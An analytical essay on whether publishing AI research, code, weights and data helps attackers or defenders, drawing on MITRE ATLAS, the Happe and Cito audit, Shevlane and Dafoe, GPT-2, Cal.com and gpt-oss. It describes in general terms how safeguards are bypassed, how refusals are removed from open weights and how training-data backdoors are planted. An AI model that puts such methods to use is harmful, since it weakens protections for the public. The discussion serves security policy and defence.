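Publishing code can also lead to flaws being fixed. Microsoft researchers studied the public code of an Anthropic tool that automates software work, and found that an outsider could make the tool reveal credentials. They told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May. An attacker who had studied the code first could have found the same flaw without reporting it.

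### MITRE's advice to publish less

The first two defences in MITRE's catalogue are forms of secrecy. The first is to limit what an organisation publishes about the AI technology in its products and services. The second is to limit the release of data, algorithms, model designs and saved weights that it uses in production, or that resemble those it uses. MITRE also suggests being careful with researchers' names, office locations and department structures, because attackers may be able to infer technical details from them.

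This advice is reasonable for the bank in the example above, because few outsiders need to know which model it adapted and its regulator can ask in private. To follow the advice, a company whose model millions of people use would have to withhold some of the information that earns points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. MITRE does not discuss what customers, researchers or the public would lose.

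Withholding documents hinders only attackers who rely on them. Others probe the system directly, which MITRE lists as a separate technique and labels "Realized". In one incident, attackers broke into AI computing clusters that the owners had left open to the internet. MITRE lists scanning for such machines as the first step.

ATLAS itself belongs to the vulnerability research that MITRE expects attackers to read. Some of its case studies reproduce malicious instructions word for word.

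### What real attackers are known to use

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that academics had misjudged how attackers work. Researchers use gradients, a mathematical tool, to find small changes to an input that will make a model go wrong. According to the paper, real attackers usually get past AI systems by much simpler means, so security teams had given academic attacks a low priority.

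One case among MITRE's incidents comes from the logs of a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. The criminals had made simple changes by hand to the company logos on their pages. MITRE lists 11 kinds of change, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. The changes got past the model that compared logos, but other parts of the system still detected the pages.

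MITRE's accounts of two other frauds contain no sign that the people behind them had used AI research. Two people in China defrauded a tax system of $77 million by deceiving its facial recognition. They bought photographs of faces on an online black market and used software to turn them into videos. In California, a man collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits by pairing stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. The company that ran the identity checks described its procedure on its website, but anyone who opened an account would have seen the same steps.

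In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* that it had seen no original or persistent attempts by hackers to break Gemini's safeguards. Those who tried had reworded their requests or copied prompts that others had published, and they had failed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group had written its own software to direct Claude, but most of its hacking tools were open-source programs for security testing.

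Attackers have also used published models. MITRE describes malware from APT28, a Russian hacking group, that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, hosted on Hugging Face, to write its commands. The group used the model only as a tool and learned nothing about its victims from it. On this evidence, real attackers readily use software, models and prompts prepared by others. There is much less evidence that they study research papers or documentation.

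That may be partly because reading leaves few traces. Investigators can reconstruct what an intruder did on a network, but usually not what the intruder read beforehand. Owners of datasets or models can sometimes see who downloaded them from their own servers, but nobody can tell who has read a printed paper. MITRE announced in its October release notes for ATT&CK, *Updates* (2026), that it had added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but did not describe how the attackers had prepared.

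The argument may also be going out of date. In 2022, an attacker who wanted to use an academic method usually had to understand the paper and write the code. Language models can now do much of both, so many more people may be able to use research that only specialists could have used then. Attackers can also benefit from a paper they haven't read by running a program based on it.

### Research that comes with attack software

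If attackers prefer material that is ready to use, they stand to gain most from research that comes with a working program. Since 2023, academics have built AI agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. These agents are usually meant to automate penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses, but they can also be used against organisations that have not agreed to it.

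Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited how researchers handle this danger in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each describing a prototype that its makers had built and tested. They found 35 of the papers through a database of academic publications and 19 more, all preprints, among those citing two early papers in the field. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and industry reports. They checked each paper against 11 questions, including whether it acknowledged possible misuse and how it handled code release.

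The makers of 21 prototypes released the source code. Another six papers included the prompts that direct the attacks but not the full code. In four papers, the researchers said they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention whether it was available. Happe and Cito count the 27 papers with code or prompts, half of the total, as material that attackers could use directly.

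Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged that somebody could misuse the work, but only eight reported a concrete step to prevent it. Four of those eight withheld the code or restricted access. Far more papers, 49, described how the researchers kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for example by running it in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards in this field commonly protect the experiment rather than the public.

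Papers that published code or prompts mentioned possible misuse more often than papers that published neither (19 of 27, compared with 12 of 27). In nine papers, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards to make their agent work. None of the nine mentioned telling the company that made the model, although researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software are generally expected to report it.

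Six leading security conferences now have ethics requirements and can reject papers that ignore them. Happe and Cito doubt that these requirements will change much, since authors can meet most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask explicitly how authors will release their code and how defenders can protect themselves. They also want researchers to report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer and allow time for a fix. They think defenders should plan for attackers whose AI does not refuse harmful instructions.

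The audit measures only what researchers wrote down, and some of the 23 papers that did not mention code may reflect deliberate caution. To test how much this could matter, Happe and Cito counted every unreleased prototype and every piece of general security advice as a countermeasure. They still found countermeasures in only 38 of the 54 papers.

The audit did not check whether any attacker had used the released prototypes, so it shows what is available but not what harm has followed. Only one of the papers reported new vulnerabilities. The rest mostly automated known attacks, which would save a skilled intruder some time but could let a less skilled one attempt attacks they couldn't before. The group that used Claude for spying wrote its own control software, so a capable attacker may not need an academic prototype. Happe and Cito acknowledge that withholding the code also prevents other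 researchers from repeating the experiments to check how capable these agents are.

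## When a publication helps defenders more than attackers

Judging whether releasing an attack prototype like those Happe and Cito counted does more harm than good requires estimating how much it adds to what attackers could already do and comparing that with how much it helps defenders. Legal and counterterrorism scholars had worked on this comparison before anyone applied it to AI.

### Earlier models

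In 2004, the American law professor Peter Swire examined two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while people in the Second World War were warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire argued that each is right under certain conditions. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he sorted cases into four types by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

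| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing the location of an army's landmines helps attackers more than defenders, because the enemy could avoid the mines and outsiders have little to teach the army about laying them. Disclosure helps defenders more with open-source software, because thousands of strangers use the program, its makers cannot warn them all in private, and any of them may spot a flaw or write the fix.

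Swire also explained why secrecy protects software less well than it protects a fortress. A hidden trap works best on an attacker who has never encountered it, but someone who can easily attack a firewall thousands of times will learn where the traps are. His model has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, though Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model rates its variables only as high or low. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire's reply, which Aitel quoted on a mailing list in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), was that an attacker can't do this when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. Most online services, including chatbots, now run on their owners' computers.

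The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, both sides search for weak points, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack them. Releasing general information speeds up both searches, so it does more good than harm when the government and the public together can use it better than the terrorists can.

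Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a US border system that compared visitors' fingerprints with those of known terrorists. Two researchers took performance figures from a government website, showed that a terrorist could evade the system, and designed a change that would help even against people who knew exactly how the system worked. The government was adopting a version of that change when Shapiro and Siegel wrote. Terrorists could have used the same figures in the meantime.

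Shapiro and Siegel also argued that publicity can help even when the government already knows about a weakness. The owner of a chemical plant would pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for the neighbours' medical care, and so has a reason to spend less on protection than society would want. Publicity can make the site safer by holding the owner accountable and putting pressure on them to spend more. Public reports on poor security at American nuclear power plants, for instance, helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

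### What attackers gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended these models to scientific research, and to AI in particular. They wanted to estimate the offence-defence balance of knowledge, meaning whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe limit the question to deliberate misuse. Their main analysis excludes accidents and wider effects such as unemployment or military instability. They also do not weigh the non-security benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. Their calculation would therefore leave out most of the benefits of model cards and system cards to customers and regulators. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for such benefits, and Shevlane and Dafoe say that their result should be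 only one input to the decision.

One of the two factors on the attacker's side is counterfactual possession, the chance that the attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Publishing does less damage if the attacker would have worked it out alone or learned it from other attackers.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone could use it. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This rule makes sense for a conference or professional body, which can set policy for many people at once. A single researcher will find it harder to follow, since holding back achieves little if a rival publishes a month later.

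The other factor is how well attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge. This depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, and on how much else they would need, such as money, equipment or skill. It also depends on whether they could exploit defensive knowledge, as when people learn from a detector's design how to avoid it. Evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers have had little capacity to use research papers and much more to use finished software.

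The two factors explain why moderately capable attackers gain the most from publication. If *a* is the chance that an attacker can apply the knowledge and *p* is the chance that the attacker would have it without publication, then publication raises the attacker's chance of using it by *a* × (1 − *p*). Shevlane and Dafoe draw the relationship as a curve without numbers, so the figures here are invented.

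| Attacker | Can apply it (*a*) | Would have it anyway (*p*) | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Competent | 80% | 10% | 72 points |
| Expert | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not so skilled that they hardly need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Where it falls depends on what the researchers publish. A deep scientific insight helps even very able people who would not have had the idea themselves. Code helps less skilled people more, because an expert could write it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train their own model.

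### What defenders gain

How much a publication helps defenders, like how much it helps attackers, depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. A publication may give defenders an idea for a defence or alert them to a danger. The alert is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed this one, but it helps little if the technology has only one obvious misuse that everyone has already thought of.

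Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to the defence. The first is how many more people will start working on a solution because of the disclosure. The second is whether an effective solution exists, which depends on whether the weakness is superficial or lies in the basic design, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. The third is how difficult it is to spread the solution. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but a new lock has to be fitted to each door separately.

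Publishing a flaw in ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less.

In other fields, publication seems to help defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Publishing how to enrich uranium helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself from one.

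### Why openness may protect less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research resembles the software case less than AI researchers tend to assume. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no software update can remove. Warning the public that any voice or article may be fake also has a drawback, because people may stop believing true information.

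The usual defence against harmful AI output is to detect it automatically, and publishing a model can help defenders do this because a good generator can help to train a good detector. But attackers can test their output against a public detector until it passes. Even a detector that works may be impractical. Catching the fake chief executive would have meant monitoring telephone calls and wrongly flagging some real ones. Large technology companies would have to build many of these defences, and they employ enough researchers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, so they may gain less from publication than weaker attackers do.

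From this they tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument is theoretical and doesn't count attacks or defences. It relies heavily on impersonation and fake text, the misuses that worried people most in 2019. There is much less reason for pessimism when the feared misuse is breaking into software, because programmers can patch the target. That reason returns when the target is a language model, because nobody can simply patch a trained behaviour.

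### GPT-2 and Grover

Shevlane and Dafoe had OpenAI's 2019 handling of GPT-2 most in mind. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. It released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

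Academics who worked on language reacted mostly with hostility to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

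Critics who accepted that the models were dangerous could still argue for openness. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models were harmless. When his own team published one in full, he said they did pose dangers, and that researchers therefore needed access to them to build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this as an example of AI researchers borrowing an argument from computer security without checking whether it held for AI.

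The best case for release came from the team behind Grover, a University of Washington model built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers reported that Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. Zellers thought existing models could do little damage, because propaganda has to stay on message and people would have to steer every article. Training the largest version had cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. The team published the smaller versions, gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied, and opened it to everyone some months later. Zellers disliked vetting applicants under rules the team had made up alone, and wanted the field to agree on common ones.

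Two of these arguments soon became outdated. In an appendix to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers had already begun to make generated text easier to steer, including with Grover itself. They recommend judging the line of research that a paper belongs to, since the weaknesses of one model may be gone in the next. Detection also proved harder than the Grover figures suggest. OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The one it finished in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. A detector that misjudged 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of a million human-written posts, while one that was 99.9% accurate would flag 1,000. OpenAI also published the detector, and acknowledged that this would help people evade it.

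By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. None had released a full-sized version, so for six months the people able to release one had held back. Then the Brown University students whose replication is in MITRE's catalogue released theirs. Their paper, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of the computing, which Google donated, at about $50,000 and stresses that two master's students with no experience of language models were able to do the work. The students took this as proof that delaying release was futile.

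The students were close to the middle of the Goldilocks zone. They could follow the published method and run a large training job, but they had not invented GPT-2. They adapted Grover's public code and kept most of its settings. One team's published code thus helped the students get around another team's decision to withhold its weights, which is a practical reason to ask what the whole field should do. Withholding the weights did not stop people with some skill and access to a great deal of computing, though it would still have delayed a spammer who had neither.

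When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had found no one doing so. Delaying the release probably did little to prevent misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that had been public since August, so anyone who wanted convincing fake text could have had nearly the same quality three months earlier. More likely, the model was too incoherent to be of much use to propagandists. In 2024, OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns were using its products, which by then had far stronger models, but that the campaigns had won little attention.

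Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded from the episode that people may be right about a danger and still misjudge when it will arrive, and that imagined future risks are therefore a poor basis for present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2024, Willison noted, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

When OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's power, Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its own history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that a gradual release had been a reasonable response to what people knew in 2019.

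The replication also gave other people a dataset to use, a benefit the framework leaves out. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' version of OpenAI's dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### The Cal.com dispute

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed the code that its own service runs on after five years of publishing it. It left a reduced version, called Cal.diy, open for hobbyists. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, chief executive Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. He argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone can point an AI at public code and have it search systematically for flaws. He compared open code to handing attackers the blueprints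 of a vault.

Cal.com's press release, *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), quoted the head of a security firm as saying that open applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. The release gave no data for that figure.

The most detailed reply came from the makers of Discourse, forum software that more than 22,000 communities use. Discourse (2026) agreed that AI finds flaws faster but drew the opposite conclusion, because defenders can run the same search. Before each release, an AI agent goes through hundreds of parts of the program one at a time. An agent must write a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw on a working copy of Discourse before a person looks at it. The process also produces a draft fix. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that these scans had found.

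Other replies supported the same conclusion. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* noted that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, appeared to be using AI to find and fix bugs in it. Some developers argued that if finding flaws is largely a matter of paying for computing, everyone who depends on an open library can share the cost, while a company with private code has to pay for the whole search itself.

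Discourse's prices weaken that argument for a company like Cal.com. A full scan of Discourse would cost about $2,000 at list prices, or around $50 through a subscription. A year earlier, the company had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security reviews. At those prices, Cal.com can easily afford to scan its private code, which attackers cannot scan. Outside volunteers used to supply expertise that a small company could not buy. If a cheap scan can do much of their work, Cal.com loses less by keeping its code private.

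Pumfleet complained that each AI scanner finds different flaws, so Cal.com had no reliable way to know whether its code was secure. His complaint unintentionally supports open code. When scanners' results differ, a company should want as many people as possible to run them and report what they find, and open code makes that easier.

Several critics said that hiding code no longer works because AI can analyse a program without its source. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* described a model that reconstructed a 1986 program from its machine code and found a subtle bug. This argument is strong for software that customers install but weaker for Cal.com, which keeps the code on its own servers and sends users only the part that runs in their browsers. Discourse conceded that closing the code may hide some of what happens on the server. An attacker who has the source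 can search it for months unobserved. Without it, the attacker has to probe the live service, where the company may notice and block the attempts, as Swire had said in reply to Aitel.

It is unclear how much Cal.com's decision changed in practice. Pumfleet said the code behind the service had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of how it checks users' identities and handles their data, so neither outside reviewers nor attackers had been able to read some of the most sensitive parts. Discourse suspected that the real motives were commercial, such as stopping competitors from copying the product. Swire had anticipated this difficulty. A later article of his, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises, treats security and competition as separate reasons for secrecy. A company can have both reasons, and outsiders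 cannot easily tell which one led to its decision.

Neither company compared break-ins at open and closed services. Discourse cited 13 years without evidence that public code made it less secure, but for most of those years attackers had no AI that could search the code. Under the framework, the case for closing the code is strongest for a hosted service that few outsiders help to review. It is much weaker for a library that thousands of companies install, because attackers would get the code anyway and many users have a reason to look for flaws.

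### How AI shifts the balance

AI systems that read code and papers change several of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. Most obviously, they raise the absorption capacity of weak attackers, who no longer have to understand a publication to use it. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects usually discuss and test fixes in public, so a clue may appear before the official announcement and long before most users have updated.

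Separate teams are also becoming more likely to find the same flaw. This was fairly rare before AI could search for flaws. Naked Security reported on a study of more than 4,300 flaws, of which 15% to 20% were found again within a year. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered nearly 90% of the known flaws in Anthropic's own benchmark. The two figures measure different things, because the benchmark directs the model to software that contains a flaw, and public descriptions of some flaws may have been in its training data. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a flaw will stay hidden because only one team has found it.

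Cheap models may be enough for part of the work. Rentier Digital describes a test by the security startup AISLE in which all eight small open-weight models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. But AISLE already knew where the flaw was, and recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

Changing the invented figures from earlier illustrates how these changes affect the Goldilocks zone. Suppose that AI gives the novice a 50% chance of applying a publication and a 10% chance of having the knowledge anyway, the competent attacker 95% and 60%, and the expert 100% and 97%. The gains from publication are then 45, 38 and 3 points, compared with 5, 72 and 10 before. The novice now gains most, and there are many more novices than experts. If AI improves further, the novice too will often find the flaw without any publication,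 so the gain will shrink again and keeping the publication secret would protect very little.

How much defenders benefit from publication depends on whether they act on it before attackers do. Cyentia, a security research firm, compared flaws whose attack code appeared before the patch with flaws that were patched first. When the attack code came first, attacks began an average of 47 days earlier, and attackers had the advantage for about 12 of the 15 months that Cyentia tracked. When the patch came first, defenders had the advantage for about eight months. These data predate today's AI agents, but the time available to defenders was already shrinking. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, put the average gap between a patch and the first attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023.

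AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks, as Discourse's draft patches show. Discourse can update every forum it hosts within hours, but communities that run the software on their own servers have to install the update themselves, and AI has done less to speed up that step. Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. According to Rentier Digital, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

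Part of the delay comes from maintainers' limited capacity to review code and reports. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects lack reliable funding. Discourse, which is better off than most projects, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI had made flaws so easy to find that Discourse could no longer judge claims fairly.

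Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of the network company Tailscale, still expects defenders to end up with the advantage. In a conversation with Pumfleet, transcribed in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026), he argued that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now check every change to it. He thought this would leave fewer flaws to find, provided that defenders get the strongest models before attackers do. Pumfleet answered that Cal.com had no access to Mythos, so it could not use the model to prepare, even though Mythos might be able to break its code. Pennarun also expected the best models to become very expensive, and thought the makers of widely used infrastructure would have to pay for them. He advised owners of small private programs who cannot afford such reviews to keep those programs off the public internet.

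## Published weights, data and training code

Advocates of publishing AI models often borrow an argument from open-source software, that enough independent reviewers will find every flaw. The evidence for this is mixed even for software. In their review, Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws. They think the argument mostly does not carry over to language models, including fully transparent ones, because models differ from software in four ways.

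### Four differences from open-source software

Someone who distrusts an open-source program can rebuild it from the published code and compare the result with the developer's version, bit by bit. This check doesn't work for a large AI model, because training it again with the same data and code produces different weights. One reason is that thousands of chips add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. An auditor can therefore read the published data and code but has no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from them. A developer could show a regulator a carefully filtered dataset and train on another one. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness does much to deter cheating when the chance of detection is so low.

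Flaws in a model are also hard to patch. Most software repairs change a few lines of code, but inexpensive repairs to a model, such as a little further training, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. Retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove a flaw, and it is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even a good repair may not reach the people who need it, because downloaded models have no established update channel and new weights may not work with a user's own modifications. An outsider who reports a flaw in a published model therefore helps defenders less than one who reports a flaw in Discourse's forum software.

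Misuse of a model often harms people who don't use it. A company that runs a flawed program would itself suffer from an attack, so it has a reason to install the repair, and each installation leaves attackers one fewer target. A person who uses a model to plan a biological attack has no reason to install a safer version, and careful users who do install it protect nobody else. The developer cannot withdraw the old version. This difference matters less for hidden instructions on a product page, because the victim is the user, who would benefit from an update.

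Finally, weights and training data are hard to interpret. Programmers write code for other people to follow, but the training data of a leading model is too large to inspect in depth, even with automated tools, and nobody can reliably predict from the weights what a model will do. This makes it easier to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A few documents in the training data can be enough to create one. If an auditor finds a backdoor, the developer can say it came from text copied from the web, where anyone might have put it, so whoever was responsible may face no consequences. This uncertainty also hinders attackers a little, because they cannot be sure what their planted text will do.

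Zingg and colleagues compare transparent models with open-source software at its best, which is a demanding standard. Transparent models look much better next to closed ones, whose customers can only send requests and study the answers. Customers of a transparent model can also search its data, read its code, examine its internal activity and retrain parts of it as an approximate check. The review is a reason not to accept openness as proof of honesty, but it is not a reason to trust closed developers more than transparent ones.

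### What auditors and attackers get from each part

Open weights let customers test the exact model they will use. Customers who rent a closed model can run the same tests, but the developer may later serve a different model under the same name without their noticing. Security researchers also benefit from open weights, as they did with probes.

Outsiders can also retrain an open model to correct behavior they object to. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* describes how Nous Research, a Texas lab, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which avoided or softened subjects that the Chinese government censors. On the lab's own test, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. The retraining used about 53 million tokens (short pieces of text), a tiny fraction of the amount used in the original training. Nous Research concluded that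 the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". This applies equally to the values that make a model refuse to help with a crime.

Attackers who have the weights can study how a model reacts internally to an input, which helps them get past its safeguards. According to Zingg and colleagues, these attacks can outperform the best ones available to people who see only the outputs, and some also work on other models. Publishing one company's weights can therefore make another company's closed model less safe. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a model and redistribute it under its original name. Users can detect the substitution by comparing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the one the developer published, though many will not check. But having the weights only marginally improves attempts to find out whether a particular text was in the training data.

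Open data is most useful for questions that a search can answer, such as whether the training data contains a benchmark's questions. It is much less useful for finding sabotage, because a saboteur can disguise the harmful material. If the developer publishes only a list of web addresses, an auditor may read a page that has changed since the model was trained, and the next developer to use the list may download something an attacker has planted. If another model generated some of the data, the new model can inherit its biases, and the auditor usually cannot examine the model that generated the data.

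Open data helps attackers mainly by showing where a model has had little safety training. In the invented refusal table, the attacker found the weakest language from published test results. With open data, they could make a good guess by counting how much text the developer used in each language. Keeping the data closed only partly prevents this, since researchers have extracted training text from closed models just by querying them.

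The argument that many reviewers find flaws works best for the pipeline, because most of it is ordinary code. Some models on Hugging Face come with malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can recognise as in any other program. A developer can also influence a model's behaviour by manipulating the order in which it sees the data, and reviewers could see that in open code too. But attackers also learn how the developer filters the training data and can write harmful text that passes the filter. This can weaken one of the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public, since removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge that it never acquired.

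Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently favours attackers who want harmful output, since repairs are expensive and attackers can keep using the old version. They suggest that a middle course, such as open weights and pipeline with closed data, may suit some users best, and do not conclude that developers should close everything. Keeping the data closed would spare a developer much of the legal risk of publishing it, but would do little for security because attackers would still have the weights, which help them most.

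### Proving how a developer trained a model

Several proposed techniques would let outsiders check that published weights came from the published data and code. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps records from the training run and a verifier repeats parts of it, but researchers have found the method fragile. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that the training happened as described without revealing the data, but it would be prohibitively expensive for any developer. Verifiable training controls the sources of variation so that an auditor can repeat the run. This takes the auditor a great deal of computing, and it has worked for models with about one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

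Attested training instead uses hardware to record how a model was trained. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware designed so that even the machine's owner can't tamper with it. When the run starts, the hardware computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The code also records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, and the result is a signed report. A user can check the signature and compute the same hashes from the published files. The hashes won't match if the developer used other data or changed the code.

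So far, attested training has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. This limit may not last, because chipmakers have begun to build trusted execution environments into the processors used for AI. Even then, users would have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody had found a way into the sealed hardware. The public could verify a run in full only if the developer published the weights, data and code, so the method does little for the customers of closed models.

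A matching report would also not make interpretation any easier. It would prove that the developer used the published dataset, but a backdoor hidden in that dataset would still pass the check. The main gain would be accountability. A developer could no longer publish one dataset and train on another, and an auditor who found something wrong in the data would know that the model had been trained on it.

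### Altered copies

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI altered all 21 of the leading open-weight models they tested.

Many people have done so and shared the results. In May 2026, the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) put the number of such models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave a figure of more than 6,500 for July. It reported in November that many were still there, although the platform had removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. A later CBS News search found more than 8,000.

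These figures count uploads under slightly different search terms, so they give only a rough idea of the growth. Even 8,000 models would be less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face. The figures also don't measure use, because people run the models on their own computers, where no developer can see the requests. NPR's evidence of harm was anecdotal. For instance, someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used such a model to research explosives. Altered models also have legitimate uses. Police can use them to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers can use them to study malicious code without refusals.

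### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it has to consider before release how much harm an altered copy could do at worst. OpenAI tried to find out in August 2025, as it prepared to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the test.

The researchers took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cyberattack, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a practice system. They then compared the altered versions with other companies' open-weight models and with leading closed models.

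The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety policy for both fields. Compared with the open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 shows whether gpt-oss is dangerous in absolute terms. Comparing it with other open models estimates how much attackers could have done without it. The second comparison is the weaker basis for deciding whether to release a model, because every developer can point to the last model someone else published, and many small increases in what attackers can do add up to a large one.

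OpenAI's approach is still better than testing the model only as released, since attackers will modify it. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than almost any attacker, so its result was probably close to the worst that anyone could have achieved at the time. But the weights will remain available as training methods improve, and someone with better training tasks may later make gpt-oss more capable. The test also covered only two kinds of harm, and the company that wanted to release the model carried it out.

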